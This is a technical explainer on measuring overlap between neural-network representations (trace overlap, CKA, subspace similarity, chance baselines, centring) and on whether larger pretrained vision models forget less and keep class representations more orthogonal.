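# Do task representations become more orthogonal as neural networks grow, and does that show separate abilities?

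## What the question asks

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a prediction by computing a series of intermediate vectors, or lists of numbers. Each vector has a direction, so researchers can measure how much the directions a network uses for pictures of cats overlap with those it uses for pictures of trucks, or how much the directions it uses for adding overlap with those it uses for choosing between "is" and "are". Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) reported in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* that the overlap between image classes shrinks as pretrained vision models (those already trained on a large general dataset) get larger. The representations of different classes therefore become more orthogonal, meaning closer to being at right angles.

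The claim that large networks keep their abilities separate could mean that the abilities produce separate patterns of activity, that separate parts of the network carry them out, or that training changed separate parts of the network. A very small network is enough to show how these meanings differ.

### A network with six weights

Suppose a network has to decide whether a picture shows an animal, and all it receives is two numbers per picture: *x₁*, the amount of fur-like texture, and *x₂*, the amount of straight edge. It first computes two intermediate numbers:

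*h₁* = relu(2*x₁* − *x₂*)

*h₂* = relu(2*x₂* − *x₁*)

The function relu (short for "rectified linear unit") turns any negative number into zero and leaves the rest alone. The network then computes a score, *h₁* − *h₂*, and a positive score means "animal". Here are three pictures, one of them a dog in front of a fence:

| Picture | Input (*x₁*, *x₂*) | Intermediate numbers (*h₁*, *h₂*) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
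| Cat | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | 3 |
| Dog | (3, 2) | (4, 1) | 3 |
| Truck | (1, 2) | (0, 3) | −3 |

The intermediate numbers are activations. Each comes from one unit, or neuron, and the two units together make up a hidden layer. The multipliers (2, −1, 2 and −1 in the hidden layer, then 1 and −1 in the score) are weights. Training sets the weights, usually by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After training, the activations change from picture to picture but the weights don't.

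artint.info's *Feedforward Neural Networks*, a textbook chapter, defines depth as the number of layers, counting the output layer, and the width of a layer as the number of values it puts out. So this network has a depth of two, and its hidden layer has a width of two. "Scale" here means the number of parameters, which are the weights plus any constants that training also sets. The smallest vision transformer that Ramasesh and colleagues used had 5.7 million parameters, in 4 transformer layers of width 256. The largest had 86.7 million, in 12 layers of width 768. "Larger" in their result thus means wider and deeper at once.

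The pair (3, 0) is the network's representation of the cat picture at the hidden layer. To compare two representations, multiply the matching entries and add up the results. This is the inner product. For the cat and the dog it is 3×4 + 0×1 = 12, for the dog and the truck 4×0 + 1×3 = 3, and for the cat and the truck 0. The cat and truck representations are orthogonal. The dog and truck representations are not, though they come closer to it than the cat and the dog do. (Longer vectors also give larger inner products, so practical measures correct for length.)

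### Interference, forgetting and ablation

The network now learns a second task on the same output, grading vehicles by size, and this truck's target score is −15. For simplicity, only the two output weights can change. Gradient descent changes each output weight in proportion to the activation that feeds it. The truck's activations are 0 and 3, so the first weight stays at 1 and the second falls from −1 to −5, which gives the truck a score of −15.

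The cat still scores 3, but the dog's score has dropped from 3 to 4 − 5 = −1, and the network no longer classifies the dog as an animal. The dog's representation had an inner product of 3 with the truck's, while the cat's had an inner product of 0.

This is gradient interference, in which weight updates for one task alter what the network has learned for another. It isn't always harmful. If the new task had raised the truck's score, the dog's score would have risen too. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, proved a general version of this for a simplified network in which only the last layer keeps learning after the first task. The less an old input overlaps with the new training data, the smaller the maximum change in its output, and with zero overlap the old predictions stay exactly the same. In an ordinary network, the hidden weights also change, so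 the representations shift during the second task and the guarantee no longer holds.

When interference makes a network lose its performance on an earlier task, this is called catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) traces the idea back to the 1980s. In 1986 Hinton and colleagues guessed that the many small updates for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. Experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 found instead that even a little training on new data wiped out much of the old learning. McCloskey and Cohen chose the word "catastrophic" because people forget so much less. The same network can learn both tasks if training alternates between them, so lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting, and it is not obvious why a bigger network should forget less.

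*The Importance of Being Lazy (2025)* notes that large language models also forget when their training data shift strongly, and says the evidence on whether scale reduces forgetting is mixed. *RL's Razor (2025)* reports that models that reached high accuracy on a set of science questions did substantially worse on earlier benchmarks, regardless of model size.

Interference concerns learning, whereas ablation tests what a network depends on while it is running. Researchers remove or replace part of the network's activity and see which abilities get worse. In the original six-weight network, setting *h₁* to zero lowers the cat's score from 3 to 0 and the dog's from 3 to −1, but leaves the truck's at −3. Setting *h₂* to zero instead leaves the cat's score at 3, raises the dog's to 4 and raises the truck's to 0. The network therefore depends on *h₁* to recognise these animals and on *h₂* to reject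 the truck.

Replacing a unit's activation with zero is crude, since the unit may seldom take that value. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, mainly used a gentler method. They wrote pairs of problems that differ in one detail, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then replaced the activations of chosen neurons on one problem with the same neurons' activations on the other, so that the neurons had plausible values, but for the other problem.

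### Classes and tasks

A class is a set of inputs that share a label, such as all the pictures of cats. A task is something the network has to do with its input, such as deciding whether a picture shows an animal, adding two numbers, or picking the verb that agrees with a noun. A task can involve many classes, and the same input can be used for many tasks.

Research on forgetting often creates several tasks by splitting up the classes of a single dataset, so different tasks may require much the same ability. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer split CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this way. Task A was to sort airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer, and Task B was to sort dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. They measured the overlap between classes and averaged it over all pairs with one class from each task, calling the result "cross-task overlap". Cat and dog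 therefore count as a cross-task pair, while cat and airplane do not, even though a network does much the same thing when it labels a dog as when it labels a cat. The tasks share even their labels in another of their experiments, where "aquatic mammal" means dolphins in the first task and whales in the second.

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, used the word in a stronger sense. They gave language models sentences about the numbers 1 to 9, such as "The number after two is three" and "Zero added to three gives three", and compared the vectors at the number word. The number is the same and the operation differs. (So do the surrounding words, which could account for part of any difference between the vectors.)

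A result about classes might not hold for tasks in this stronger sense, for three reasons. First, training a classifier directly rewards it for telling cats from trucks, but a language model gets no such direct reward for keeping addition separate from comparison. Both tasks also require knowing how big a number is, which is a reason for them to share representations. Second, cats and trucks look different, so the low overlap between their representations may come partly from the images, whereas two tasks can receive the same input. Third, a single procedure can handle classes whose representations do not overlap at all. The six-weight network represents the cat and the truck orthogonally, but it uses one ability, telling animals from other things, on both.

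Class overlap also depends on the task a network was trained on. In their 2020 experiments, Ramasesh and colleagues trained some networks to distinguish only among animals or only among objects, and others on a mixture of both. They argued that the networks then showed different patterns of forgetting because only training on the mixture pushes a network to represent animals and objects differently.

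### Three claims

The first claim, which this report calls the overlap claim, is that representations overlap less in larger models. Researchers can test it by running models of several sizes on the same inputs and comparing their activation vectors at a stated layer, without intervening in the networks. The vision result supports a version of this claim for classes.

The function claim is that different abilities depend on different parts of the network. Han and colleagues collected 46 tasks from language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning, and argue that large language models rely on largely distinct sets of neurons for tasks from different domains. Testing the function claim requires an intervention such as ablation, because a neuron can be active during a task that doesn't depend on it.

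The storage claim is that different weights hold different abilities. In the extreme case, each task has its own network, and van de Ven and colleagues point out that nothing is then forgotten. The claim is harder to test within a single network. Ablation can identify the neurons an ability needs, but it changes activations, and each activation depends on all the weights below it, so the result doesn't show which weights hold the ability. Experiments on the weights themselves come closer to showing this. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu trained networks on one set of five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other, then reset the weights of some layers to their values from before the second task. Resetting the layers nearest the output recovered much more of the lost accuracy than resetting those nearest the input. This suggests that the forgetting was mostly in the later layers, but it doesn't show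 that each task had its own weights.

Everyday wording can blur the difference between what a network stores and what it computes. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer write that pretrained models "store representations of different classes with much less overlap" than models trained from scratch, but they measured activations, which the network computes anew for each picture.

It is natural to infer separate abilities from orthogonal representations, because a network both processes its inputs and learns through inner products. A unit multiplies incoming activations by its weights and sums the results, so it responds to vectors that lie along its weights and gives zero for vectors orthogonal to them. If adding numbers and checking grammar produced orthogonal representations, later units could pick up one and ignore the other, which sounds like separate machinery. Weight updates also depend on inner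 products, so in the cat and truck example, training on one left the other's score unchanged, as if the two were stored separately. Researchers in the 1990s were already proposing sparse or orthogonal representations as a remedy for forgetting.

The inference may be less safe in general than it is in the six-weight network. That network's hidden activations can never be negative, so an inner product of zero means that no unit is active for both pictures. Many layers in modern networks allow negative activations, so the inference needs a separate argument there.

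The storage claim also depends on what counts as a change, because a network may keep an ability even when the layer it relies on changes a great deal. In the example, training on the truck multiplied one of the output weights by five, but the cat's score did not change. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu make the same point about methods that keep weight updates orthogonal, where the layers near the output can change by any amount without causing forgetting.

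### Similarity between models is a different matter

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as networks grow, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even when one has trained on images and another on text. This well-known hypothesis appears to conflict with the idea that task representations become more orthogonal with scale.

The two statements compare different things. Overlap is a relation between two sets of vectors inside one network. Huh and colleagues compare the kernels of different networks, where a kernel is the table of inner products between one network's representations of its inputs. A second small network might represent the cat as (0, 3), the dog as (1, 4) and the truck as (3, 0). The two units have swapped roles, but the inner products are still 12, 0 and 3, so the two kernels match exactly. They could match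 just as exactly if both networks represented cats and trucks with heavy overlap. Large models could also all converge on a shared arrangement in which unrelated things are nearly orthogonal.

Huh and colleagues mostly compared nearest neighbours. For each input, they listed the inputs with the closest representations in one model, did the same in the other model, and counted how many inputs appeared in both lists. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks shared more neighbours with one another. Huh and colleagues also compared language models with vision models, using captions and the images they describe. The overlap was larger for more capable language models but reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. They leave open whether that is high or low.

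Hu and colleagues contrast this convergence with the idea that networks prevent interference by giving each task its own subspace (the set of directions that a group of vectors spans). They also found that digits and number words occupy different regions within the same model, and called this contrary to the Platonic hypothesis. This is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it sounds, because a comparison of kernels measures the internal arrangement of vectors, and two groups of vectors can have the same arrangement in different places. Hu and colleagues went on to find roughly this for different number tasks.

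Later work has also narrowed the convergence result. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that several common similarity scores rise with a model's width even when the two sets of representations are unrelated, and that picking the best-matching pair of layers similarly inflates scores for deeper models. Their correction shuffles the pairing between inputs many times to estimate the score expected by chance. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one widely used global score, but stayed near 0.85 on a score based on nearest neighbours. Larger models do seem to become more similar in which inputs they place close together, but there is little evidence that their whole geometry converges. Studies of overlap within a model have a similar problem,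 because the small and large networks they compare usually differ in width too.

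## How overlap between representations is measured

The vision result is based on the trace overlap, a score from 0 to 1. Ramasesh and colleagues introduced it in the 2021 conference version of *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, and their later scaling study used it to compare models of different sizes.

To compute it for two classes A and B, run the network on pictures from class A and write each picture's representation as one row of a matrix f_A. With *n* pictures and a layer of width *P*, the matrix has *n* rows and *P* columns. Do the same for class B to get f_B. The scaling study read the representations at the penultimate layer, the last one before the classification output, after training on Task A. Multiplying the two matrices gives

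Σ_AB = f_A f_Bᵀ

where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. This is a table of inner products, with a row for every picture in A and a column for every picture in B. The trace overlap is

S_AB = Tr(Σ_AB Σ_ABᵀ) / √( Tr(Σ_AA Σ_AAᵀ) × Tr(Σ_BB Σ_BBᵀ) )

The trace, Tr, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. For any matrix Σ, Tr(ΣΣᵀ) is the sum of the squares of all its entries. So the numerator is the sum of the squared inner products between every A picture and every B picture. The denominator does the same within each class, which corrects for the length of the vectors and the number of pictures.

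In the six-weight network, let A be the cat (3, 0) and the dog (4, 1), and let B be the truck (0, 3). The inner products between A and B are 0 and 3, and their squares sum to 9, which is the numerator. Within A, the inner products are 9 for the cat with itself, 17 for the dog with itself, and 12 for the cat with the dog, which appears twice in the table. The squares of these four entries sum to 658. Within B, the only entry is 9, and its square is 81. The trace overlap is 9 / √(658 × 81), or about 0.04.

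The scaling study somewhat loosely describes the numerator as an estimate of the inner product between random vectors from the two classes. It estimates the *squared* inner product, and squaring removes the sign. If the vectors of one class point in exactly the opposite direction to those of the other, their trace overlap is 1, the same as if they pointed in the same direction.

### A cosine between two matrices

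The formula becomes easier to interpret after one algebraic step. The trace of a product stays the same when the last matrix moves to the front, so

Tr(Σ_AB Σ_ABᵀ) = Tr(f_A f_Bᵀ f_B f_Aᵀ) = Tr(f_Aᵀ f_A f_Bᵀ f_B)

Now write M_A for f_Aᵀ f_A and M_B for f_Bᵀ f_B. These are the second-moment matrices of the two classes. Each has *P* rows and *P* columns, and the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the activation of unit *i* times the activation of unit *j*, summed over the pictures. They are "uncentred" because the calculation doesn't subtract the average activation first. The same step on the denominator gives

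S_AB = Tr(M_A M_B) / √( Tr(M_A²) × Tr(M_B²) )

Because both matrices are symmetric, Tr(M_A M_B) is the sum of the products of their matching entries. This is the inner product of the two matrices when each is treated as a list of *P*² numbers, and Tr(M_A²) is the squared length of the first list. The trace overlap is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two second-moment matrices. In the example, M_A has rows (25, 4) and (4, 1) and M_B has rows (0, 0) and (0, 9), so the sum is again 9.

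Two extreme cases show what the score responds to. Suppose first that each class is so tight that all its pictures have the same representation, m_A or m_B. Then M_A is *n* m_A m_Aᵀ, and the score reduces to

S_AB = (m_A · m_B)² / (|m_A|² |m_B|²)

which is the squared cosine of the angle between the two means. Squaring makes the numbers look small. A trace overlap of 0.25 corresponds to a cosine of 0.5 and an angle of 60 degrees, and even an overlap of 0.1 corresponds to about 72 degrees.

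Now suppose instead that both classes are clouds centred on zero that spread equally in every direction. Both second-moment matrices are then multiples of the identity matrix, so the trace overlap is 1. But in a wide layer, a vector drawn from one cloud is almost always nearly orthogonal to a vector drawn from the other, with a squared cosine that averages 1/*P*. An overlap near one therefore shows only that the two classes are spread over the same directions in similar proportions, not that their vectors are aligned. An overlap near zero does mean that the vectors of the two classes are nearly orthogonal, except for vectors too short to affect the overlap much.

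Real classes have both a mean and some spread. If C_A is the covariance matrix of class A, which describes how its vectors vary around their mean, then M_A / *n* = m_A m_Aᵀ + C_A. The numerator, per pair of pictures, becomes

(m_A · m_B)² + m_Aᵀ C_B m_A + m_Bᵀ C_A m_B + Tr(C_A C_B)

Classes overlap if their means are aligned, if the mean of one lies in a direction along which the other varies, or if both vary along the same directions. Suppose two classes have orthogonal means of length 1, and both also vary along a third direction, perhaps one that tracks the picture's brightness. If the variance in that direction is 1, the trace overlap is 0.5. If the variance shrinks to 0.25, the overlap falls to 0.06, although the means have not moved. A larger network could therefore reduce the overlap by packing each class more tightly around its mean, without making the means more orthogonal.

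### Other measures

The cosine between class means distinguishes between these two explanations. It keeps the sign and leaves out the spread, so in the brightness example it is zero before and after.

Another option is to compare the subspaces that the two sets occupy. Take the *k* directions along which each set varies most, its top principal components. They span a *k*-dimensional subspace. The first principal angle between two such subspaces is the smallest angle between any vector in one and any vector in the other. The next is the smallest angle available among directions orthogonal to the pair just used, and so on until there are *k* angles. In their 2021 study, Ramasesh and colleagues computed a "subspace similarity",

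(1/*k*) ‖V_kᵀ U_k‖²

where the columns of V_k and U_k are the top *k* directions of the two sets and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. This equals the average squared cosine of the principal angles. The wall and the floor of a room are planes that meet at a right angle, but they share a line, so their principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees and their similarity is 0.5.

Trace overlap also adds up squared cosines between the directions of two sets, but it weights each direction by how strongly the set extends along it, so one strong direction can determine the score. Subspace similarity gives the top *k* directions equal weight and ignores the rest, so its value is sensitive to the choice of *k*. If *k* equals the full width, both subspaces are the whole space and the similarity is 1 for any network.

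Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is easy to confuse with trace overlap because the formulas are almost the same. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing two layers or two networks. X holds the activations of one set of neurons on *n* inputs, and Y holds the activations of another set of neurons on the same *n* inputs. After centring each column,

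CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes centred kernel alignment (CKA) as the cosine of the angle between two centred kernel matrices. In the same notation, the trace overlap is ‖f_A f_Bᵀ‖² / (‖f_A f_Aᵀ‖ × ‖f_B f_Bᵀ‖). It differs from CKA in that it swaps the roles of rows and columns and omits the centring.

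The swap changes whether the pictures or the neurons must match. CKA requires each row of X to come from the same picture as the corresponding row of Y, but the neurons can differ, even in number. A CKA score between pictures of cats and pictures of trucks would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of which cat to pair with which truck. *ReSi* (2025), a benchmark of similarity measures, includes the requirement of matching inputs in its general definition. Trace overlap can compare different pictures, as long as corresponding columns of f_A and f_B come from the same neuron.

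When two tasks share their inputs, both scores can be computed, and they can take opposite extreme values. For example, a network might represent the number *n* as *n* times a vector **a** when it adds and as *n* times a vector **b** when it compares, with **a** and **b** orthogonal. The trace overlap is then 0 because every inner product between the two tasks' representations is 0, but CKA is 1 because the numbers are arranged the same way in both tasks.

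### What chance alone would give

Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space tend to be nearly orthogonal. Let U and V be two random *k*-dimensional subspaces of a *P*-dimensional space, with projection matrices Π_U and Π_V. Multiplying a vector by Π_U keeps the part that lies in U and removes the rest. The subspace similarity, Tr(Π_U Π_V) / *k*, measures how much U and V overlap.

Average Π_V over all the orientations the second subspace could have. No direction is special, so the average must be some multiple of the identity matrix. The trace of a projection matrix is the dimension of its subspace, here *k*, and the trace of the identity is *P*, so the multiple is *k*/*P*. The expected similarity is therefore

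(1/*k*) × (*k*/*P*) × Tr(Π_U) = (1/*k*) × (*k*/*P*) × *k* = *k*/*P*

At the widths of the three vision transformers in the scaling study, this gives:

| Width *P* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.004 | 0.039 | 0.195 |
| 516 | 0.002 | 0.019 | 0.097 |
| 768 | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.065 |

The chance level falls by a factor of three from the smallest model to the largest, so a study could find less overlap in wider models even if no network had learned to separate anything. This matters more when the measured overlap is small. A chance level of a few hundredths could explain little of a drop from 0.5 to 0.3, but most of a drop from 0.05 to 0.02.

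Trace overlap also has a chance level. If one class's representations are randomly rotated, their expected trace overlap with the other class is √(d_A d_B) / *P*. Here d_A is (Tr M_A)² / Tr(M_A²), a standard measure of how many directions a set effectively uses. It is 1 for a tight cluster and *k* for a set spread evenly over *k* directions. The formula depends only on the two second-moment matrices, so researchers can calculate the chance level for every pair of classes in every model.

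The score also depends on the number of pictures. Suppose the vectors in both classes are normally distributed with equal spread in every direction, so that the true trace overlap is 1. With *n* pictures from each class and a layer of width *P*, the computed score is about *n* / (*n* + *P*), because the inner product of each picture with itself inflates the denominator. With 1,000 pictures per class, that is about 0.80 at width 256 and 0.57 at width 768. Real classes occupy far fewer directions than the layer has, so the bias should be much milder, but it still makes wider layers look more orthogonal, which is the claimed effect of scale.

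A random rotation is the wrong comparison for layers whose activations can't be negative, because two vectors with no negative entries can't point in opposite directions and usually overlap. If each unit takes an independent, normally distributed value and ReLU then sets the negative ones to zero, two unrelated vectors have a cosine of about 0.32, whatever the layer's width. This may partly explain why Ramasesh and colleagues found less overlap in vision transformers, whose activations can be negative, than in ResNets, an older image architecture in which ReLU normally comes just before the penultimate features.

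### Centring

A network's representations of different inputs often share a large component. Suppose there are ten classes, each a tight cluster, with means **u** + **a**₁, **u** + **a**₂ and so on up to **u** + **a**₁₀, where **u** and **a**₁ to **a**₁₀ are mutually orthogonal unit vectors. The classes share **u**, and each also has one direction of its own.

Any two class means have an inner product of 1, which comes entirely from **u**, and each mean has a squared length of 2. Their cosine is therefore 0.5 and their trace overlap is 0.25, so by both measures the classes are well short of orthogonal.

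Centring the data subtracts the average of all ten means, which is **u** plus a tenth of the sum of the **a** vectors, so the shared **u** disappears. The inner product between two different classes becomes 0 − 1/10 − 1/10 + 1/10 = −1/10, and the squared length of each is 1 − 2/10 + 1/10 = 9/10. The cosine is now −1/9. The trace overlap is 1/81, or about 0.01, so centring has reduced the overlap between the same ten classes from considerable to almost none.

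The small negative cosine is a by-product of centring. Centred class means add up to zero, so they can't all be orthogonal, and with *C* classes arranged symmetrically the cosine between any two is −1/(*C* − 1). With only two classes it is −1, so two tight classes of equal size always point in opposite directions after centring. Trace overlap ignores the sign, so the score is 1 for any such pair. Centring over only the two classes being compared therefore makes the measurement useless, and the average subtracted has to come from a wider set.

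Whether the shared part changes with network size also matters for a scaling claim. If **u** has length 0.5 instead of 1 in a larger network, the uncentred cosine drops from 0.5 to 0.2. The centred cosine stays at −1/9 because only the shared part has shrunk.

Whether to centre the data depends on the question. For studying forgetting, there is a good case for leaving the data uncentred, as the formula in the scaling study does, because interference in the last layer depends on the raw inner product, and **u** contributes to that. Centring is more appropriate for testing whether the network has separate directions for separate classes, because **u** carries no information about which class a picture belongs to.

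Subtracting each class's own mean leaves only the spread within the classes, so two classes with quite different means score 1 if they vary in the same way. The subspace similarity in the 2021 study uses centred activation matrices, so it measures shared variation and leaves out any constant shift between tasks.

### A few dominant dimensions

In language models, one or two dimensions can account for most of the cosine between two representations. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, examined BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, each with 12 layers of width 768. Because a cosine is a sum over dimensions, they could compute how much each dimension contributed on average across 500,000 random pairs of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Wikipedia. If all dimensions contributed equally, each would supply about 0.1% of the total. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single dimension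 supplied at least 99%.

A unit with a very large average activation, called a "rogue dimension", can dominate the cosine similarity between two representations. In XLNet's final layer, one unit had an average activation of 180, while the others averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. At those values, two tokens with nothing else in common would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

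A constant offset like this raises every cosine, and centring would remove it. But some of the dominant dimensions also vary a lot from token to token, and centring does not fix that. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one dimension from XLNet's final layer and recomputed the cosines, the new values explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones. For layer 11 of BERT, the figure was 5%. The pairs of tokens that looked most alike after the removal were mostly different from those that had looked most alike before.

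They then set each dimension to zero in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The dimensions that dominated the cosine did not dominate the predictions, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer. So a cosine in these models can depend mostly on dimensions that have little effect on the model's predictions. This problem affects trace overlap more than a plain cosine, because trace overlap multiplies squared activations together, so a dimension ten times larger than the others counts ten thousand times as much.

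If such dimensions grew or shrank with model size, overlap would change with scale even if the rest of the representation did not. The four models are too similar in size to show whether this happens. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. After this step, cosines agreed better with people's judgements of which words are similar. However, dividing by the standard deviation changes the angles between vectors, so some orthogonal vectors will no longer be orthogonal.

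### Orthogonal under which inner product?

The angle between two representations depends on the scale of each hidden unit, which can change without affecting the network's output. In the six-weight network, multiplying the weights that feed *h₁* by 10 and dividing the output weight on *h₁* by 10 leaves every score unchanged. But the dog's representation changes from (4, 1) to (40, 1), and its cosine with the truck falls from 0.24 to 0.02. If the weights that feed *h₁* are instead divided by 10 and its output weight is multiplied by 10, the dog becomes (0.4, 1) and the cosine rises to 0.93. All three networks classify every picture identically, even though their dog and truck representations differ greatly in how orthogonal they are.

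The cat and the truck stay orthogonal throughout this example because no unit is active for both. When activations can be negative, rescaling one unit can make orthogonal vectors overlap. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but doubling the first unit turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6. Kornblith and colleagues point out that applying any invertible matrix to the activations entering a fully connected layer leaves the output unchanged if the inverse is applied to the layer's weights.

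Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, work out which claims remain true under transformations of this kind. The transformations preserve the dimension of a subspace and whether two subspaces share a direction, but not angles, lengths or orthogonality. The claim that two tasks use subspaces with no direction in common is therefore more robust than the claim that they use orthogonal subspaces. It is also much weaker, since two small subspaces of a wide layer will almost never share a direction exactly.

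How much a representation can be transformed without changing what the model computes depends on where in the network it comes from. Attention layers in a transformer compute vectors called queries and keys, but use only the inner products between them. If an invertible matrix is applied to all the queries, another matrix applied to all the keys can cancel its effect, so the angles among the queries can change while the model's computation stays the same. Yao and colleagues note that this particular transformation doesn't change the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, so it gives no reason to distrust angles measured there.

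Park, Choe and Veitch, in their 2024 work on the linear representation hypothesis (the idea that a model represents concepts as directions), raised the problem for the output of a language model. The model has a vector λ for the text so far and a vector γ for each possible next token. It takes the inner product of λ with each γ and turns the results into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between them. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the consequence. Choose any invertible matrix A and any constant vector γ₀, and replace λ with A⁻ᵀλ (the transpose of A's inverse, applied to λ) and γ with A(γ − γ₀). The new inner product is

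(A⁻ᵀλ)ᵀ A(γ − γ₀) = λᵀγ − λᵀγ₀

The last term is the same for every token, so the softmax cancels it and the probabilities don't change. We therefore can't use the model's predictions to choose between values of A, even though the choice changes the angle between the λ vectors of two different texts.

Park, Choe and Veitch addressed this problem by choosing an inner product, the "causal inner product", under which concepts that can vary independently of each other are orthogonal. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes the benefit as a single geometry for both reading concepts out of activations and steering the model by adding vectors to them. In a study of scale, however, finding that such concepts are orthogonal under this inner product would be uninformative, because it was chosen to make them so.

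The ordinary inner product of raw activations is still worth taking seriously because it bears on how a network learns. The rescaled versions of the six-weight network give the same answers but would learn differently, because the size of each weight update depends on the activations. Kornblith and colleagues make a similar argument for CKA, which stays the same when the activations are rotated or all scaled by the same factor, but not under other linear transformations. Raw angles therefore have a definite meaning for gradient interference, and through it for forgetting. Their meaning for the function claim is less clear, because the same computation can have many different sets of angles.

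### Controls for a claim about scale

Suppose a study reports that overlap falls as models grow and concludes that larger models learn to keep classes or tasks apart. Several checks would make the conclusion more convincing:

- Compare models of equal width, or report each score next to the chance level for that width. The vision transformers in the scaling study differ in width, but the ResNets all have the same width multiplier and differ in their number of residual blocks, so the *k*/*P* effect can't explain the trend there.
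- Measure overlap in untrained networks of the same sizes on the same pictures. This shows how much comes from the images and the architecture. A random rotation gives a further baseline, or a random shuffling of the units where activations can't be negative.
- Use the same inputs for every model, with many more inputs per class than the layer has dimensions, and check that the score has stopped changing as the number grows.
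- State the layer and repeat the measurement at others. The penultimate layer of a 4-layer network may not be doing the same job as that of a 12-layer one.
- Report the scores before and after centring on the average over all classes, and again after standardising or after removing the few largest dimensions. A trend that disappears at one of these steps was a trend in the shared component or in the dominant dimensions.
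- Report the cosine between class means and the spread within classes alongside the trace overlap, and compare models that fit the first task equally well, since a better fit may simply mean tighter clusters.
- Use more than one measure. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found that widely used scores for comparing networks often disagree, even on whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations.

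## Class representations in larger vision models

Ramasesh and colleagues tested whether pretrained networks forget less as they get larger. They found that larger networks do forget less, then measured how much the class representations overlapped to see whether that might explain the result.

They studied three vision transformers, with 5.7, 19.6 and 86.7 million parameters, and five ResNets, with 14.0 to 62.6 million parameters and 26 to 200 layers. They pretrained all eight image classifiers on ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million photographs in roughly 26,000 labelled categories. They then trained each network for 500 steps on one half of CIFAR-10 (Task A) and another 500 on the other half (Task B). Each task had its own output layer, so training on Task B left Task A's output weights unchanged, and any forgetting came from changes in the layers the two tasks shared.

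### How much the networks forgot

A low learning rate on Task B reduces forgetting of Task A but may leave Task B only partly learned, so a single forgetting score can be misleading. Ramasesh and colleagues therefore tried several learning rates, tested both tasks at many points during Task B training, and compared the best combinations of Task A and Task B accuracy that each network could reach. Larger networks did better in both families. The smallest transformer lost about 6.5% in Task A accuracy while it learned Task B, and the largest lost less than 0.5%. In earlier work, a ResNet18 lost close to 40% with no protection against forgetting, and 5% when its training on the second task included stored examples from the first.

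Larger networks also learned Task A better, with the smallest transformer reaching 95.3% accuracy and the largest 99.4%. To test whether this explained the result, the researchers stopped training the pretrained ResNets on Task A early, so that their accuracy matched that of ResNets trained from scratch. The pretrained networks still forgot much less, and the larger ones forgot least. Size made little difference among the ResNets trained from scratch, so scale helped only with pretraining.

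The pattern held on six other image datasets, though its strength varied. Ramasesh and colleagues fitted a power law to the best average error on the two tasks. For transformers on photographs of house numbers, the exponent was −0.31, so doubling the parameters cuts the error by about a fifth. For ResNets on flowers, it was −1.53, so doubling them cuts the error by about two thirds. They also gave the largest transformer ten tasks in a row, each with ten classes from CIFAR-100, and it lost 1.8% per task on average. Training on Task A for ten times longer than necessary did no harm. That finding may not generalise, since *The Importance of Being Lazy* mentions an earlier study in which longer training removed the benefit of scale.

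The same networks forgot much of their pretraining. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the largest transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-21k fell from 47.7% to 43.0%, and the largest ResNet's fell from 44.6% to 20.8%. Fine-tuning on house numbers reduced the transformer's accuracy to 30.2% and the ResNet's to 0.3%. A network that barely forgets one half of CIFAR-10 while learning the other can therefore still forget nearly all of its pretraining if the new data are different enough.

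In an appendix, Ramasesh and colleagues extend the forgetting experiment to language models with 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters (excluding embeddings). They trained the models on film reviews and then on Wikipedia, and the best joint accuracy on the two again improved with size. They measured only how well the models predicted tokens, not how much their representations overlapped, so the paper's finding about orthogonality comes entirely from image classifiers.

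### How much the classes overlapped

After training on Task A, the trace overlap at the penultimate layer, averaged over the 25 cross-task pairs of classes, was 0.907 for a ResNet101 trained from scratch and 0.466 for a pretrained one. The overlap fell with network size for pretrained networks in both families, but had no clear trend for ResNets trained from scratch.

If each class forms a tight cluster, the trace overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between two class means. An overlap of 0.907 then means an angle of about 18 degrees, and 0.466 means about 47 degrees. Pretraining increased the angle considerably in this network, but only to about halfway between parallel and orthogonal.

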